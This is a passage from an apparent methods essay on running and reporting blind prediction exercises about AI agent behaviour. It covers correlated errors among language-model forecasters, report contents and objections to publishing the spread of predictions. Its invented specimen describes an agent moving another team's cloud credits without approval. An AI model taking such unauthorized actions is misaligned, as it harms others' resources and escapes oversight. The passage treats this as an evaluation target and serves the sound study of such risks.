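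Newer models seem to make this worse. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 as judges of which of two answers is better. Each was right in 91% to 93% of cases, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the effective number of independent judges was only 1.4. Adding weaker models to a group of six leading ones raised the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8. Yet this mixed panel was right slightly less often (91.5%) than the three leading models by themselves (93.3%), because the effective number measures the judges' independence but not their accuracy.

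These studies concern right and wrong answers, but the results are similar for numerical estimates, which are closer to predicted rates. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) asked 15 small and medium-sized models to estimate quantities that can only be guessed at, and pooled the answers by geometric mean. Pooling thirty answers from the same model reduced the error by a median of 1.7%. The thirty answers to a question varied independently around their average, but that average was usually wrong. Across questions, the errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.91, compared with 0.59 for two answers from different models.

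Fortuna and Bertalanič also let the models see each other's answers and revise their own. After three rounds, the spread within a group had fallen by 93%, but the error the group shared had hardly changed. A client shown only the final answers would have seen almost perfect agreement, even though the answers were about as wrong as before.

Forecasts of real events show the same weakness. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten forecasts by GPT-5.1 with web search made them only a little more accurate, improving the Brier score by 6.6%. The forecasts became much more coherent, and a measure of contradiction, which compares a model's probability for an event with its probability for the opposite, fell by 76%.

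Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports a correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three older models on 568 yes-or-no questions, which would make the three worth about as much as 1.2 independent forecasters. This figure probably overstates how alike the models are. Two forecasters who answer about 50% to everything will both be about 50 points too high when the event doesn't happen and 50 points too low when it does, so their errors are almost perfectly correlated even if they reasoned separately. The problem is smaller for predicted rates, where the outcome isn't forced to be 0 or 1.

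Choosing dissimilar models can make a combined forecast more accurate. In *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026) used 113 questions to look for the best way to divide five forecasts per question among models. The best combination used four models. Grok 4 was the third most accurate by itself, but leaving it out reduced accuracy the most, because its forecasts differed most from those of the other leading models. Aitchison and colleagues chose the combination on the same questions they scored it on and give no confidence intervals, so the exact gains are uncertain.

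Organisers should not count ten teams that all consulted the same model as ten independent opinions. They can group the teams by declared model and report how much of the spread lies between the groups.

### What the report should contain

Cooke holds that expert judgement needs the same quality controls as other scientific data. Research Outreach lists his four principles as accountability, neutrality, fairness and empirical control. The SSHAC guidelines turn accountability into a practical test, which is whether an outside reviewer could reproduce the analysis from the documents. For a blind prediction exercise, that requires the following:

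| Item | What to give |
|---|---|
| Question | The registered wording, with the definition of the behaviour, the rate to predict and the date of registration |
| Information | The full information pack, the teams' questions and the answers, and any access to the model |
| Predictions and outcome | Every team's prediction and range, next to the observed count and its reference interval |
| Spread | The measure chosen in advance, with its uncertainty and the number of teams |
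| Pooled value | The result, the rule and when the organisers fixed it, with the results of other common rules |
| Reasons | What each team expected the agent to do and why, and which earlier result it started from |
| Dependence | Shared members, methods and language models, and any results a team had already seen |
| Deviations and exclusions | Every change to the plan, and every prediction or run left out, with the reason and the result if it had stayed in |

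The outcome belongs in the same table as the predictions, because a reader who has to look for it in another document may never compare the two. One more line, giving the results under the other pooling rules, lets the reader see whether the decision depended on the choice of rule.

A short summary can carry most of this. The following specimen uses the six-team example with some invented details:

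> Six teams predicted how often the agent would move another team's cloud credits without approval. We counted completed transfers, including reversed ones, but not failed attempts. The teams had the full prompts and sample tool outputs but no access to the model. They predicted 0.2%, 1%, 2%, 5%, 10% and 30%. We ran the agent once in each of 200 different scenarios, and it made the transfer in 12 of them (6%; 90% reference interval 3.7% to 9.2%). Only the 5% prediction lies inside this interval. A typical team was within a factor of 5.9 of the group's geometric mean, but with six teams the true factor could be anywhere from 3 to 77. Our registered pooling rule, the arithmetic mean, gave 8.0%, which is above the agreed limit of 4%. The median (3.5%) and the geometric mean (2.9%) were below it. The three lowest teams expected the agent to stop and report the problem, and the three highest expected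 it to put the task first. Two teams consulted the same language model. We repeated one crashed run, as planned, and excluded no predictions.

The summary gives the range of predictions, 0.2% to 30%, before the pooled value of 8.0%, so that readers see the spread first. It also states that the decision depended on the rule.

### Current practice in AI

Published AI work already covers parts of this list. OpenAI's registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 came from one group using one main method, so they show error but not how far independent analysts would have differed. The joint tests by government AI safety institutes involved several evaluators but no predictions. The protocol by Schulz and Scheuber comes closest, because it requires researchers to publish every forecast beside every observed difference, along with the spread, the prompts, the number of runs and the model versions.

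For each important result in a system card, the document that describes a model's tests and risks at release, a developer could add one column for what its staff had predicted and another for what outside teams had predicted. A rate of 6% means something different if everyone expected 0.1% than if everyone expected 5%, because such a large error shows that the developer also misunderstood the model.

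When several language models grade each transcript, the report should also include how often they disagreed, and should calculate uncertainty from the number of transcripts, not the number of votes. Hossain and colleagues compared treating every vote as a separate observation with counting each graded item once. In simulated comparisons of two systems on one type of question, they found a significant difference in 79% of cases when they treated votes as separate observations and in 52% when they counted each item once.

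### Objections to publishing the spread

People will cherry-pick from a published spread. A company could quote the team that predicted 0.2%, and its critics the team that predicted 30%. But if the predictions were kept secret, the organisers could pick a convenient team or pooling rule without anyone noticing. When all six predictions are public, anybody can point out the other five. A pooling rule fixed in advance also gives journalists and regulators an obvious figure to quote.

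Analysts have more reason to object. A team that publicly misses by a factor of 30 may lose clients, even if its method was sound and it was just unlucky. Teams that fear this will shift their predictions towards what they expect from the others, so the exercise will understate their disagreement. In the Brexit study, experts gave their estimates confidentially to the facilitator. Organisers of an AI exercise can likewise protect teams by publishing the predictions under code names and listing the participants separately.

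If predictions are anonymous, clients can't learn which teams are accurate, and in a small field the method alone may still identify the team. Permanent code names would at least let clients track each team's record over several exercises, and a team could reveal its code name when it wished. But developers who predict the behaviour of their own models should be named, because the public has a strong interest in knowing how well they understand what they release.

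Cost is the most serious objection, but it applies to hiring several teams, not to publishing their predictions. In the American control-room study, one team spent 250 hours on its analysis. Language models are far cheaper, but a dozen of them may be worth only two or three independent forecasters. The SSHAC guidelines address cost by offering four levels of study, and an AI exercise can similarly start small. If three independent teams all predict rates far below the limit, a fourth is unlikely to change the decision, though it could still expose an error that the first three share. If their predictions fall on both sides of the limit, the client learns that one analyst's answer would not have been enough and can decide whether to spend the money on more teams or a larger test.
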